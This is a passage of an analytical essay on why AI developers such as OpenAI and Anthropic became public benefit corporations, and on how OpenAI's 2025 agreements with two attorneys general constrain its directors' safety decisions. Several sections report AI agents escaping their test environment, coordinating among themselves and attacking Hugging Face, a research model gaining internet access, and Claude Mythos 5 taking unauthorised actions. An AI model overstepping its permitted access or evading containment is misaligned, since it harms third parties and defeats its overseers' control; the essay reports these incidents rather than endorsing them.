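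The mission-only rule came out of OpenAI's negotiations with two state attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. They had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. OpenAI's original plan, of December 2024, would have had directors balance profit against the public benefit, as at any other PBC. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings made the rule a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General's Office (2025), dated October 27, 2025, contains the same rule.

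Suppose OpenAI's board were deciding whether to delay the dangerous model. Other PBC boards may decide that $3 billion in profit outweighs the hospitals, but OpenAI's directors have to leave the shareholders' $3 billion out of the decision. In Hohfeld's terms, they have lost the liberty to favour profit. In the formal model, c falls to zero, so a director who follows the rule delays if she puts any value on the extra safety.

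OpenAI's charter gives its directors a better defence against shareholders who are angry about a delayed launch. A director of another PBC can answer that the law allowed her to delay, while an OpenAI director can answer that the charter forbade her to consider the shareholder's financial interests. That rule probably protects cautious directors better than the safe harbor does.

A determined board could still find ways around the rule against considering shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary corporation may help other people as a means of making money for shareholders, and OpenAI's directors could do the reverse and treat revenue as a means of benefiting humanity. They might say that the company needs $3 billion for safety research, or that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival takes its customers. A director could argue that considering the company's ability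 to pay for its mission is different from considering its shareholders' financial interests.

Much also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Launching a model that can attack hospitals surely does. The safety team's budget probably does too, though a director might call it a commercial matter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had fought the original plan, calls the rule critical but expresses regret that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission conflict, such as lobbying. The ordinary balancing duty applies to those decisions.

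The rule may conflict with the statute, because section 365(a) requires every PBC board to weigh its shareholders' financial interests and OpenAI's charter sometimes forbids this. The California agreement relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a charter to limit the board's powers. Laster's remarks in the Meta case suggest that a judge might accept this, but Alexander thought companies could not rewrite fiduciary duties for themselves. A shareholder who lost money in a delay could argue that the rule conflicts with the statute, but those who bought their stock after the rule was in the charter would get little sympathy.

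### Who can stop or punish OpenAI's directors

The agreements also give the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated public benefit or sell the company, so a simple majority of shareholders cannot drop the mission.

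The attorneys general provide a further check beyond the committee. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". An attorney general can therefore act for the hospital patients against the nonprofit's directors, who must use their control of the PBC for the mission. No attorney general has this role at Anthropic, because no charity controls it.

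California's agreement gives Bonta several ways to keep watch:

- Senior people at the PBC must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own voting rights. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.
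- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing.

An attorney general who was notified of a proposed sale and objected to it would still have to persuade a judge to stop it. Stopping a launch would also require a judge's order. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, or if the nonprofit kept PBC directors who were undermining the mission.

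The nonprofit is an awkward enforcer because it has nearly the same directors as the PBC. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. If the PBC's directors neglected the mission, most of the people with the power to remove them would be those same directors. The agreement requires annual training on keeping the two sets of duties separate, which seems a modest remedy. In the model, F is close to zero when directors have to impose the penalty on themselves.

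The nonprofit also has money at stake, because it received 26% of the PBC's stock and will get more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and might bias the committee's decisions about releases. The other shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes followed ownership and the nonprofit's 26% opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining stock would have to support it.

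### The first year under the agreements

A September assessment by staff of two advocacy groups (Not For Private Gain, 2026) rates OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It rates OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because outsiders can't check those eight. It rates three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent. The other four are partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

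Its doubts about the mission-only rule come mainly from an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents brought down one of OpenAI's own servers. Staff fixed the server, and the hacking tests started again three days later.

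This is good evidence of carelessness but weak evidence that anybody broke the mission-only rule, because a board can keep to the mission and still supervise its engineers badly. The rule limits what directors may consider, and staff apparently did much of this. Not For Private Gain acknowledges having no information on whether the safety committee had any part in these decisions or even heard about the earlier escapes.

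Any rule about directors' reasons is hard to enforce from outside the company. An OpenAI director who approves a launch to make money has a motive to keep that reason out of the minutes, so a plaintiff or an attorney general would have to find it in emails and testimony.

The committee's use of its power to stop releases is easier to check, and the evidence is more favourable. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. The quoted testimony does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue the company gave up. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

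The assessment also criticized OpenAI for not yet having named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the agreements required it to do by late October. On September 9 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took the seat and joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreements, accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

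California has used its powers against OpenAI. When Attorney General Bonta dropped his objections in October 2025, he said the concessions he had won ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Less than a year later, he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

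Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

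An order to hand over the profits would penalise launching too soon, because it would take away the money that made the launch attractive. The company would bear that penalty, and its directors would feel it only indirectly. Bonta filed the suit in the court that the 2025 agreement names for disputes, but the claims Boone describes are deception and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community at large). California could bring such claims against Google or Meta, neither of which is a PBC.

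## What the developers said about their reasons, and what their choices show

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has come closer than anyone to saying that her company chose its corporate form for legal protection. At Stanford in February 2024, an audience member asked what Anthropic owes its investors while it tries to make AI safe. Amodei (2024), in *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI*, replied that the company had become a public benefit corporation (PBC) "exactly for this reason". She said that if Anthropic held back a future model, which she called Claude 7, because it was unsure the model was safe enough, being a PBC would leave it "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits". She thought a traditional corporation would run a much bigger risk, but added that the protection was not perfect.

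She probably overstated the difference, because a suit over an ordinary delay would most likely fail against any Delaware board. But founders' motives depend on what they believe about the law, and she evidently believed benefit-corporation status made lawsuits less of a threat.

### What Anthropic's founders were choosing between

In the same answer, Amodei said the founders had also considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company (LLC) and an ordinary corporation. They chose a PBC partly because it let them have investors and issue equity.

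A nonprofit has no shares to sell. An ordinary corporation can sell shares, but its directors may give up profit for the public's sake only if they expect shareholders to gain in the end. An LLC's owners run it largely under a contract among themselves, so it can take investors' money and still put a mission first if the contract says so. But many venture capital funds avoid LLCs, mainly for tax reasons. A PBC issues ordinary stock and lets its directors weigh the public's interest.

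The wish to issue equity explains why Anthropic is not a nonprofit, but not why its founders didn't choose an ordinary corporation, which can issue equity just as easily and is more familiar to investors. Amodei explained that choice by citing two advantages of a PBC: its social mission and its protection from lawsuits.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, gave TIME a similar account in 2024, saying that PBC status would make it harder for shareholders to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. A company earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, he said, but longer testing gives it more confidence that a launch will be safe. Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model it was unsure about. Israel also said that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce the mission.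 These remarks suggest that he did not see PBC status mainly as a way to bind directors.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave TIME a broader reason. He thinks markets handle many things well but don't account for some of AI's risks, such as systems that act autonomously, threats to national security and damage to the economy. He wanted a company equipped to deal with all of them. Protection from lawsuits would help, and so would directors who had to answer to somebody other than investors.

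When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it said public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives the board "legal latitude" to consider harm to outsiders when deciding, for example, whether to release an AI system. But the company "didn't feel it was enough". PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay them in stock. Anthropic created the Trust to supply the missing accountability.

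A month later, Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, wrote that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility" while still making money for investors. They called PBC status the first step and never mentioned protecting directors from lawsuits.

These accounts are consistent if the founders saw PBC status as the protective part of the design and the Trust as the binding part. Israel's remark about flexibility and the company's complaint that flexibility was not enough both fit that reading.

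### Reasons given after the choice

The founders chose benefit-corporation status in 2021, but all of these explanations date from 2023 or 2024. People often remember their reasons as tidier than they were, and companies prefer to give reasons that make them look good.

Amodei and Israel also gave their interview a few months after OpenAI's nonprofit board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. TIME reports that, the weekend after the firing, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, and one reason he gave was that even the directors chosen by the Trust owe duties to shareholders. The interview was a chance to reassure investors about those duties and to reassure everyone else that the duties would not force a dangerous launch.

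Even so, the founders probably had legal protection in mind. Anthropic was raising billions of dollars at the time, so it had a reason not to advertise that shareholders would find it harder to sue. The 2023 announcement, published before Altman's firing, already referred to legal latitude to weigh the effects of a release against shareholders' financial interests.

Documents from 2021 would be better evidence than anyone's recollection. The original charter states a purpose but gives no reason for choosing the benefit-corporation form. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, Anthropic says that its first major investment agreements, from 2021, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later elect directors. TIME dates the decision to set up a separate body to 2023. Anthropic would have been unwise to invent a term in agreements its own investors had signed. If the footnote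 is right, the founders were already planning in the year they formed the company to make some directors answer to outsiders, which counts against the idea that they wanted only protection and thought of accountability later. However, the committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023, so the founders had legal protection for the first two years without that accountability.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes the balancing duty. In 2023 it wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance the three interests. On the cover of its 2026 registration statement, it tells investors that it is "required" to do so. The later wording is closer to the statute. But the earlier wording may be better evidence of Anthropic's motive, because in 2023 the company was explaining its choice to the public, while in 2026 it was warning people who might later sue.

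### OpenAI already put its mission first

Before OpenAI adopted the benefit-corporation form, by contrast, its for-profit arm was an LLC whose governing agreement already made the duty to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the passage and explains that the agreement had changed the LLC's fiduciary duties to match those of the nonprofit that controlled it. Delaware gives LLCs much more freedom than corporations to change these duties. OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit and was under no obligation to try.

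An investor who sued this company over a delayed model would have been complaining about something they had agreed to in writing. The PBC statute gives directors less protection, because it requires them to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain pointed out that even directors chosen by the nonprofit might decide the balance required them to favour profit. The nonprofit could fire them, but their replacements would owe the same duty.

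| | Old LLC | Plan of December 2024 | PBC since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance them | Mission alone on safety and security, balance on other matters |
| Who controls the board | The nonprofit | Shareholders, including the nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| What investors hold | A capped share of profits | Ordinary stock | Ordinary stock |

OpenAI presented the weaker duty as an improvement. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) complained that the old structure did not let its board "directly consider the interests" of the people who would finance the mission. A duty to balance gives both OpenAI and Anthropic what they wanted. It loosens an ordinary corporation's commitment to profit, which gives directors the freedom Anthropic's founders wanted them to have to consider more than investors' interests.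 It would also have loosened OpenAI's commitment to its mission, allowing the board to take investors' interests into account.

In the same statement, OpenAI gave money as the main reason for the change. In 2019 it had estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence. By the end of 2024 its rivals were investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI said investors who put in such sums wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Altman repeated the argument in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published the following May. He wrote that the cap on profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but that with many strong competitors, OpenAI should have "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". According to Fortune, he told reporters the same day that a PBC was simply easier to understand.

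Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers gave more detail in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that many potential investors had turned the company down because its equity was so unusual, and that those who did invest had insisted on a change of structure in the near future. The letter compares OpenAI with Musk's xAI, which had raised more than $12 billion, and with Meta and Google, which planned to spend $65 billion and $75 billion on AI that year.

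The lawyers were trying to persuade a regulator not to block the restructuring, so they had a strong incentive to make the old structure sound unworkable. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who also signed Not For Private Gain's letter, told Engadget that early investors could earn up to 100 times their money under the cap, and that he found it hard to believe such a limit would deter anyone. But later investors faced lower caps, and many would have had other objections, such as the difficulty of selling their stakes.

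The investors' contracts are better evidence of OpenAI's reasons than the lawyers' letter. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional structure, according to The Fletcher School. Engadget reported that it had less than two years to do so. OpenAI agreed to those terms before it published its reasons, and missing the deadline would have been expensive. When the plan was nearly final, its chairman, Taylor, repeated in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the change would enable the company to raise the capital it needed.

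Altman may also have had more personal reasons. In 2024 he told some shareholders that a benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control was one possibility, according to a person who heard him. The Information reported the remark and added that such a change could lead to a stock market listing and might give Altman a stake in the company, as some investors wanted.

OpenAI's December 2024 statement, Altman's letter and the lawyers' letter never mention protecting directors from shareholders' lawsuits. A June 2024 press report that the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2024) reproduced says benefit corporations have this protection, but the reporters seem to be describing this type of company rather than OpenAI's motives. They also mention that investors could get a quicker return on the roughly $14 billion they had put in.

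### Keeping a buyer away

Somebody inside OpenAI did give protection as a reason for becoming a PBC, though the concern was takeovers, not delayed launches. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly wants to buy its 'freedom' through a for-profit restructuring ticket* summarises an October 2024 Financial Times report in which an anonymous source said that the change would give OpenAI "even more flexibility" to turn away unwanted buyers.

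This made legal sense, although nobody had tested it. Jens Dammann told Engadget that he was fairly confident the Revlon rule did not apply to PBCs, and Cook ruled the same way more than a year later. But Dorff doubted that PBC status would add much to the protection OpenAI already had, because he thought a nonprofit would not have to sell even when an ordinary company would.

Dorff is probably right about the old structure, but OpenAI planned to leave it. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have given up control, and a bidder could have tried to win over the other shareholders. PBC status would then have replaced some of the protection that the plan removed, so a board that cared about staying independent could reasonably have wanted it.

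OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that it did not think PBC status would be enough to prevent a hostile takeover. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that OpenAI then considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights in the new company so that it could block hostile bids. Three months later, OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control. Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of her approval, and only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors (Delaware News, 2025). A hostile bidder therefore can't gain control of the board by buying everyone else's stock. OpenAI still became a PBC, although preventing a takeover was by then a much weaker reason to do so.

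### Why OpenAI did not become an ordinary corporation

Fundraising explains why OpenAI left its old structure, but not why it chose a PBC. An ordinary corporation would have offered investors the same stock on even more familiar terms.

OpenAI's links to a charity probably ruled that out. Dorff told Engadget that a nonprofit's assets have to stay dedicated to its purpose. This nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of the for-profit arm. The company could hardly have asked two attorneys general to approve a transfer of that control to directors who owed their loyalty to shareholders alone. With a PBC, it could at least tell them that the mission would be in the new company's charter.

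In his letter, Altman also gave other developers' use of the PBC as a reason, calling it the standard structure for labs "like Anthropic and X.ai". Using the same form as competitors has two advantages that have little to do with lawsuits. The form is easier to sell to investors because they have already accepted it elsewhere and don't have to study it, and it makes the company look no less responsible than its competitors.

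OpenAI could also have become a PBC much sooner. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it said no existing structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission. Engadget notes that Delaware had already offered the PBC for nearly six years. If OpenAI's leaders considered the form at all, they preferred a contract that put the mission first and capped investors' profits. They moved to the PBC when investors wanted more, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for greater protection from investors.

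### Inflection and xAI

Inflection promised to improve human well-being and productivity, which explains what it meant to do as a benefit corporation but not why it chose that form. Its founders might have made the same promise whether they wanted protection from lawsuits or a way to recruit idealistic engineers. The company's later history doesn't show which motive they had either. Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 without buying the company, so Inflection's directors never had to refuse a takeover bid.

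xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status a year before Altman mistakenly cited it as a model. OpenAI's lawyers apparently did not know either, since they still called xAI a Nevada PBC in their letter to California's attorney general. xAI dropped the status in the same months that Musk was first suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

Musk's decision to give up the form so soon is weak evidence about what its protection is worth to a Delaware company with many outside investors. The company was about to spend far more of its investors' money, so the timing would be strange if he had adopted the form mainly to protect directors. But directors in Nevada need the protection less, because the state's ordinary corporation law already lets them consider the interests of society and generally spares them damages unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation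 of the law. Musk also controlled the company, so nobody was likely to vote its directors out against his wishes.

The company's decision to drop benefit-corporation status within about a year is stronger evidence that its founder did not want the law to hold him to a public purpose, since a founder who wants that usually keeps the status longer. Reputation may better explain why the company adopted it, because the company got credit for the status when it started and few people noticed when it gave it up. Its statement of purpose was also boilerplate that a business in an unrelated field could have used.

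### A reason, the main reason or the only reason

People who say that AI developers became PBCs to protect their directors could mean that protection was one reason, the main reason or the only reason.

Legal protection was a reason for choosing the form if the people who chose it knew about the protection and wanted it. An Anthropic founder and the company's general counsel have both said that this was the case there, and the company's earlier statements about legal latitude support them. At OpenAI, an anonymous employee mentioned an advantage relating to takeovers. The remark may well be accurate, but it does not show that the board gave that advantage any weight.

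To show that legal protection was the main reason, we would have to know what the founders would have done if directors of ordinary corporations were already just as free to favour safety. The best evidence would be emails and legal advice from the time that ranked the options. Without such records, the next best evidence is which alternatives the founders rejected. Anthropic's founders rejected the ordinary corporation, which offered the same access to equity. The clearest practical advantage they have named for a PBC is that directors could hold back a model with less fear of being sued. Protection is therefore a good candidate for the main reason they preferred a PBC to an ordinary corporation.

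Two possibilities make it hard to conclude more than this. The founders may have wanted a public mission in the charter because it would help attract researchers, who had many other offers, or because they thought a company like theirs ought to have one. They may also have wanted protection mainly so that the Trust could work, since directors of an ordinary corporation could not safely follow trustees who told them to put humanity first. In that case, protection would be the main reason for choosing the form, but only as a means to the founders' real aim.

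The claim that OpenAI became a benefit corporation mainly to protect directors who put safety before profit is very hard to defend. Under a deadline from its investors, the company moved from a contract that put the mission first to a statute that only requires directors to balance the mission against profit. If the attorneys general had not demanded a rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, the board would have ended up less protected against shareholders than before.

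Legal protection was not the developers' only reason. Amodei mentions the social mission in the same sentence as the lawsuits, and OpenAI cited its need for money in every official explanation it gave.

### The terms the companies could have added

The optional terms a company adopts under Delaware's statute may also indicate its motives. Its charter can treat directors' failure to balance the required interests as disloyalty or bad faith, which would expose them to damages that exculpation normally prevents. Its charter or bylaws can also require it to report on its public benefit more than once every two years, publish the reports, and use a third-party standard or obtain third-party certification.

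Founders who wanted only to protect directors would leave all of these out, because each one gives critics either a better claim or better evidence. Founders who wanted to bind directors would probably adopt most of them, but those who cared about safety could sensibly reject the loyalty term, even if they wanted strict accountability. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance interests, and their own financial interests are part of that balance. If failing to balance were disloyal, a director who delayed a model without considering what the delay would cost could have to pay for the lost profit. The same rule would apply to a director who launched it without considering the hospitals, but fewer shareholders would be willing to sue.

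Whether founders require public reports is a fairer test of their reasons. Publishing a report every year takes some staff time and may cause a careful board a little embarrassment, but it does not make it easier to sue a director for delaying a launch. An outside standard would also stop the board from judging its work by its own criteria. Founders who wanted the public to be able to catch a careless board would have good reasons to require both annual reports and an outside standard.

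Anthropic's 2023 announcement and the article by its lawyers describe at length how the company went beyond the basic form, including the Trust's voting power, its access to information and the process for changing its rules. Neither mentions terms such as a duty to publish reports or accept an outside standard. This doesn't prove that the charter lacks them, since a charter can contain terms that nobody advertises, but both pieces were obvious places to mention them.

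Anthropic's founders still tried to bind the board, by letting trustees replace directors. This is a more powerful mechanism than an annual report, whose readers can only complain. The founders gave this power to a small group initially chosen by the company, rather than to shareholders, judges or the public, which suggests whom they trusted. The founders' own 50.1% vote, which they added for the stock market listing, follows the same pattern.

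OpenAI's yearly public report goes beyond what the statute requires. But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the report, does not require an outside standard or certification, and it does not treat a director's failure to balance interests as a breach of the duty of loyalty. Its toughest terms, such as the rule about safety decisions and the nonprofit's veto over changes to the mission, have no counterpart on the statute's list of options.

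These terms are poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because the attorneys general negotiated them. The company's first proposal is better evidence. Dorff observed that it did not mention any contracts or charter terms that would hold the new PBC to its mission. By contrast, when OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in 2019, it published the clause that put the mission ahead of profit. Without the attorneys general, OpenAI would apparently have adopted the statute's balancing duty and added little to it.

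A founder interested only in legal protection would have chosen the December 2024 plan, but the plan fits equally well with a company that wanted to satisfy its investors quickly and saw no reason to accept restrictions nobody had yet demanded. The deadline in the investors' contracts makes the second explanation more likely.

Both companies also kept their stated purposes very broad. Dammann warned Engadget that a company devoted to a broad enough version of the public good "can always defend every decision". A charter could instead forbid the release of any model that fails a named safety test, or require outside testers to approve each launch. Such terms would bind directors much more tightly, but a test written in 2021 would have been useless by 2026. Anthropic put its detailed testing promises in a separate safety policy, which the board can revise without asking shareholders.

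## Whether boards with this protection have acted differently

Long before anyone founded an AI company, more than thirty American states had constituency statutes that let directors put other people ahead of shareholders when deciding whether to sell the company. If permission alone changes how boards behave, employees, customers and communities should have gained something from sales made under these statutes.

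### What directors did with permission in takeovers

In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita looked for those gains in more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms over two decades, all negotiated by directors covered by such a statute. These firms often load a company with debt and cut its costs, so employees and lenders have reason to worry. The researchers read the terms of each deal and recorded what the directors had obtained for shareholders, for executives and themselves, and for everyone else.

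Shareholders, executives and directors all did well. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020), the researchers report that the contracts gave other groups "very little protection" from the risks of private equity control. Where a contract did promise something to employees or a town, they judged the promise mostly cosmetic. They conclude that the statutes failed.

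One objection is that these groups already have their own contracts. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained*, a 2020 ProMarket article by the same researchers, concedes that an employment agreement may entitle staff to benefits if the new owner fires them, and that suppliers may have similar terms. But this defense of the directors suggests that the constituency statutes were unnecessary, because they make little sense unless such contracts leave people exposed.

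A more serious problem is that the sample includes only companies whose boards agreed to sell, so it leaves out any board that rejected a buyer to protect employees. A board could also have chosen the bidder that would treat employees better without writing any protections for them into the contract.

The comparison with AI developers is loose in other ways too. Constituency statutes mostly apply whether or not a company wanted them, whereas founders choose to form a public benefit corporation (PBC). The statutes also don't require directors to balance interests, as PBC law does. The ProMarket article attributes the statutes' failure partly to the fact that nobody had a right to enforce them. PBCs are only slightly better in this respect, since only their shareholders can sue over the balance.

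The study is still a useful warning that legal protection may change few votes. In the director model, removing legal risk changes the vote of a director only if they were already close to favouring safety, and few of the directors who sold to private equity seem to have been close to favouring their employees. If AI developers' boards turn out to be more cautious, their founders' convictions could explain it at least as well as the statute.

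### Anthropic keeps Claude in the laboratory

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it that summer. The following March, the company said it had preferred to use the model for safety research and had not wanted to speed up AI development. It said it was releasing Claude now that other companies' public models had nearly caught up.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have been the most expensive of all. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Some of them might have become Anthropic's customers if Claude had come out first. But hardly anyone foresaw that demand, and even OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, so Anthropic's directors probably didn't think they were giving up billions of dollars.

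They also had business reasons to wait. The company was about a year old, had little computing power to spare for customers, and could use Claude to improve its next model. It had few shareholders who might object. The largest investor in its 2022 funding round, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was also funding research on AI risk.

### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

By 2026 Anthropic had much more revenue to lose. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded its means of controlling them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them.

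That argument is reasonable, and also convenient for a company that would file to sell stock to the public a few months later. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the industry, thinks Anthropic gave up a "veneer of safety" once it stopped being useful. She calls the change a strategic announcement that the company is "open for business" in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

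The change lost Anthropic some trust but no revenue, whereas keeping the promise might one day have cost it a great deal. Fear of competitors explains the change better than fear of shareholders, because section 365 already allowed the directors to keep the promise at the shareholders' expense, while PBC status gives a company no protection from its competitors. Anthropic was still giving up some business for its principles, however, as it was losing federal customers that same month over its dispute with the government about military use.

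### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a model as capable. On June 9 it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction delayed general sales of this kind of model by about two months, though Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up.

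Critics already had a commercial explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", or promoting a product by stressing how dangerous it is. Calling a model too powerful to sell does generate good publicity. But Anthropic probably did not invent the danger, since Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of one of its own models four months later because of its hacking ability.

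An ordinary board could have defended the same restriction without mentioning humanity, because a serious attack would have hurt the company too.

Anthropic was less willing to accept a restriction imposed by someone else. In June the American government limited access to Anthropic's models through what The Next Web calls the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, said that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capability, and warned that the precedent could halt new releases by every leading developer. Its response suggests that it wanted to make these decisions itself, though it may also have sincerely believed that its own restriction was justified and the government's was not. As far as shareholders are concerned, a PBC's board is free to make such decisions itself.

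### The pauses of summer 2026

On August 7, 2026, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It slowed the release and told the White House. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

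OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research but did not give a dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring system would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company says it will not bill customers for this computing power. The delay to Astra was short, since customers were using the model by September 11, five weeks after OpenAI slowed its release.

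OpenAI said it paused training because it needed time to bring its safeguards up to the level of its models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework also committed it to pausing development once a model reached the critical threshold. Anthropic had withdrawn a comparable promise six months earlier. OpenAI kept its promise, but announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework.

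OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Computing power was also scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A company short of capacity loses less by training more slowly, but the shortage came after the August pause and so can't fully explain it.

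Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. At the start of September, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, which presumably slowed some of its products.

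Both companies were preparing to sell stock to the public. Nolan describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers to a rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

OpenAI soon had to pause again. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. California's attorney general was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face, so another escape could have cost the company far more than eleven days of lost training.

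These pauses are consistent with OpenAI's mission-only rule, which bars its directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. They are also consistent with how an ordinary company might act if its leaders feared its product was dangerous. OpenAI's August statement refers to its mission but mentions neither shareholders nor the board. If executives made the decision, the safe harbor did not apply to them, because it covers only directors.

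### Google and Meta

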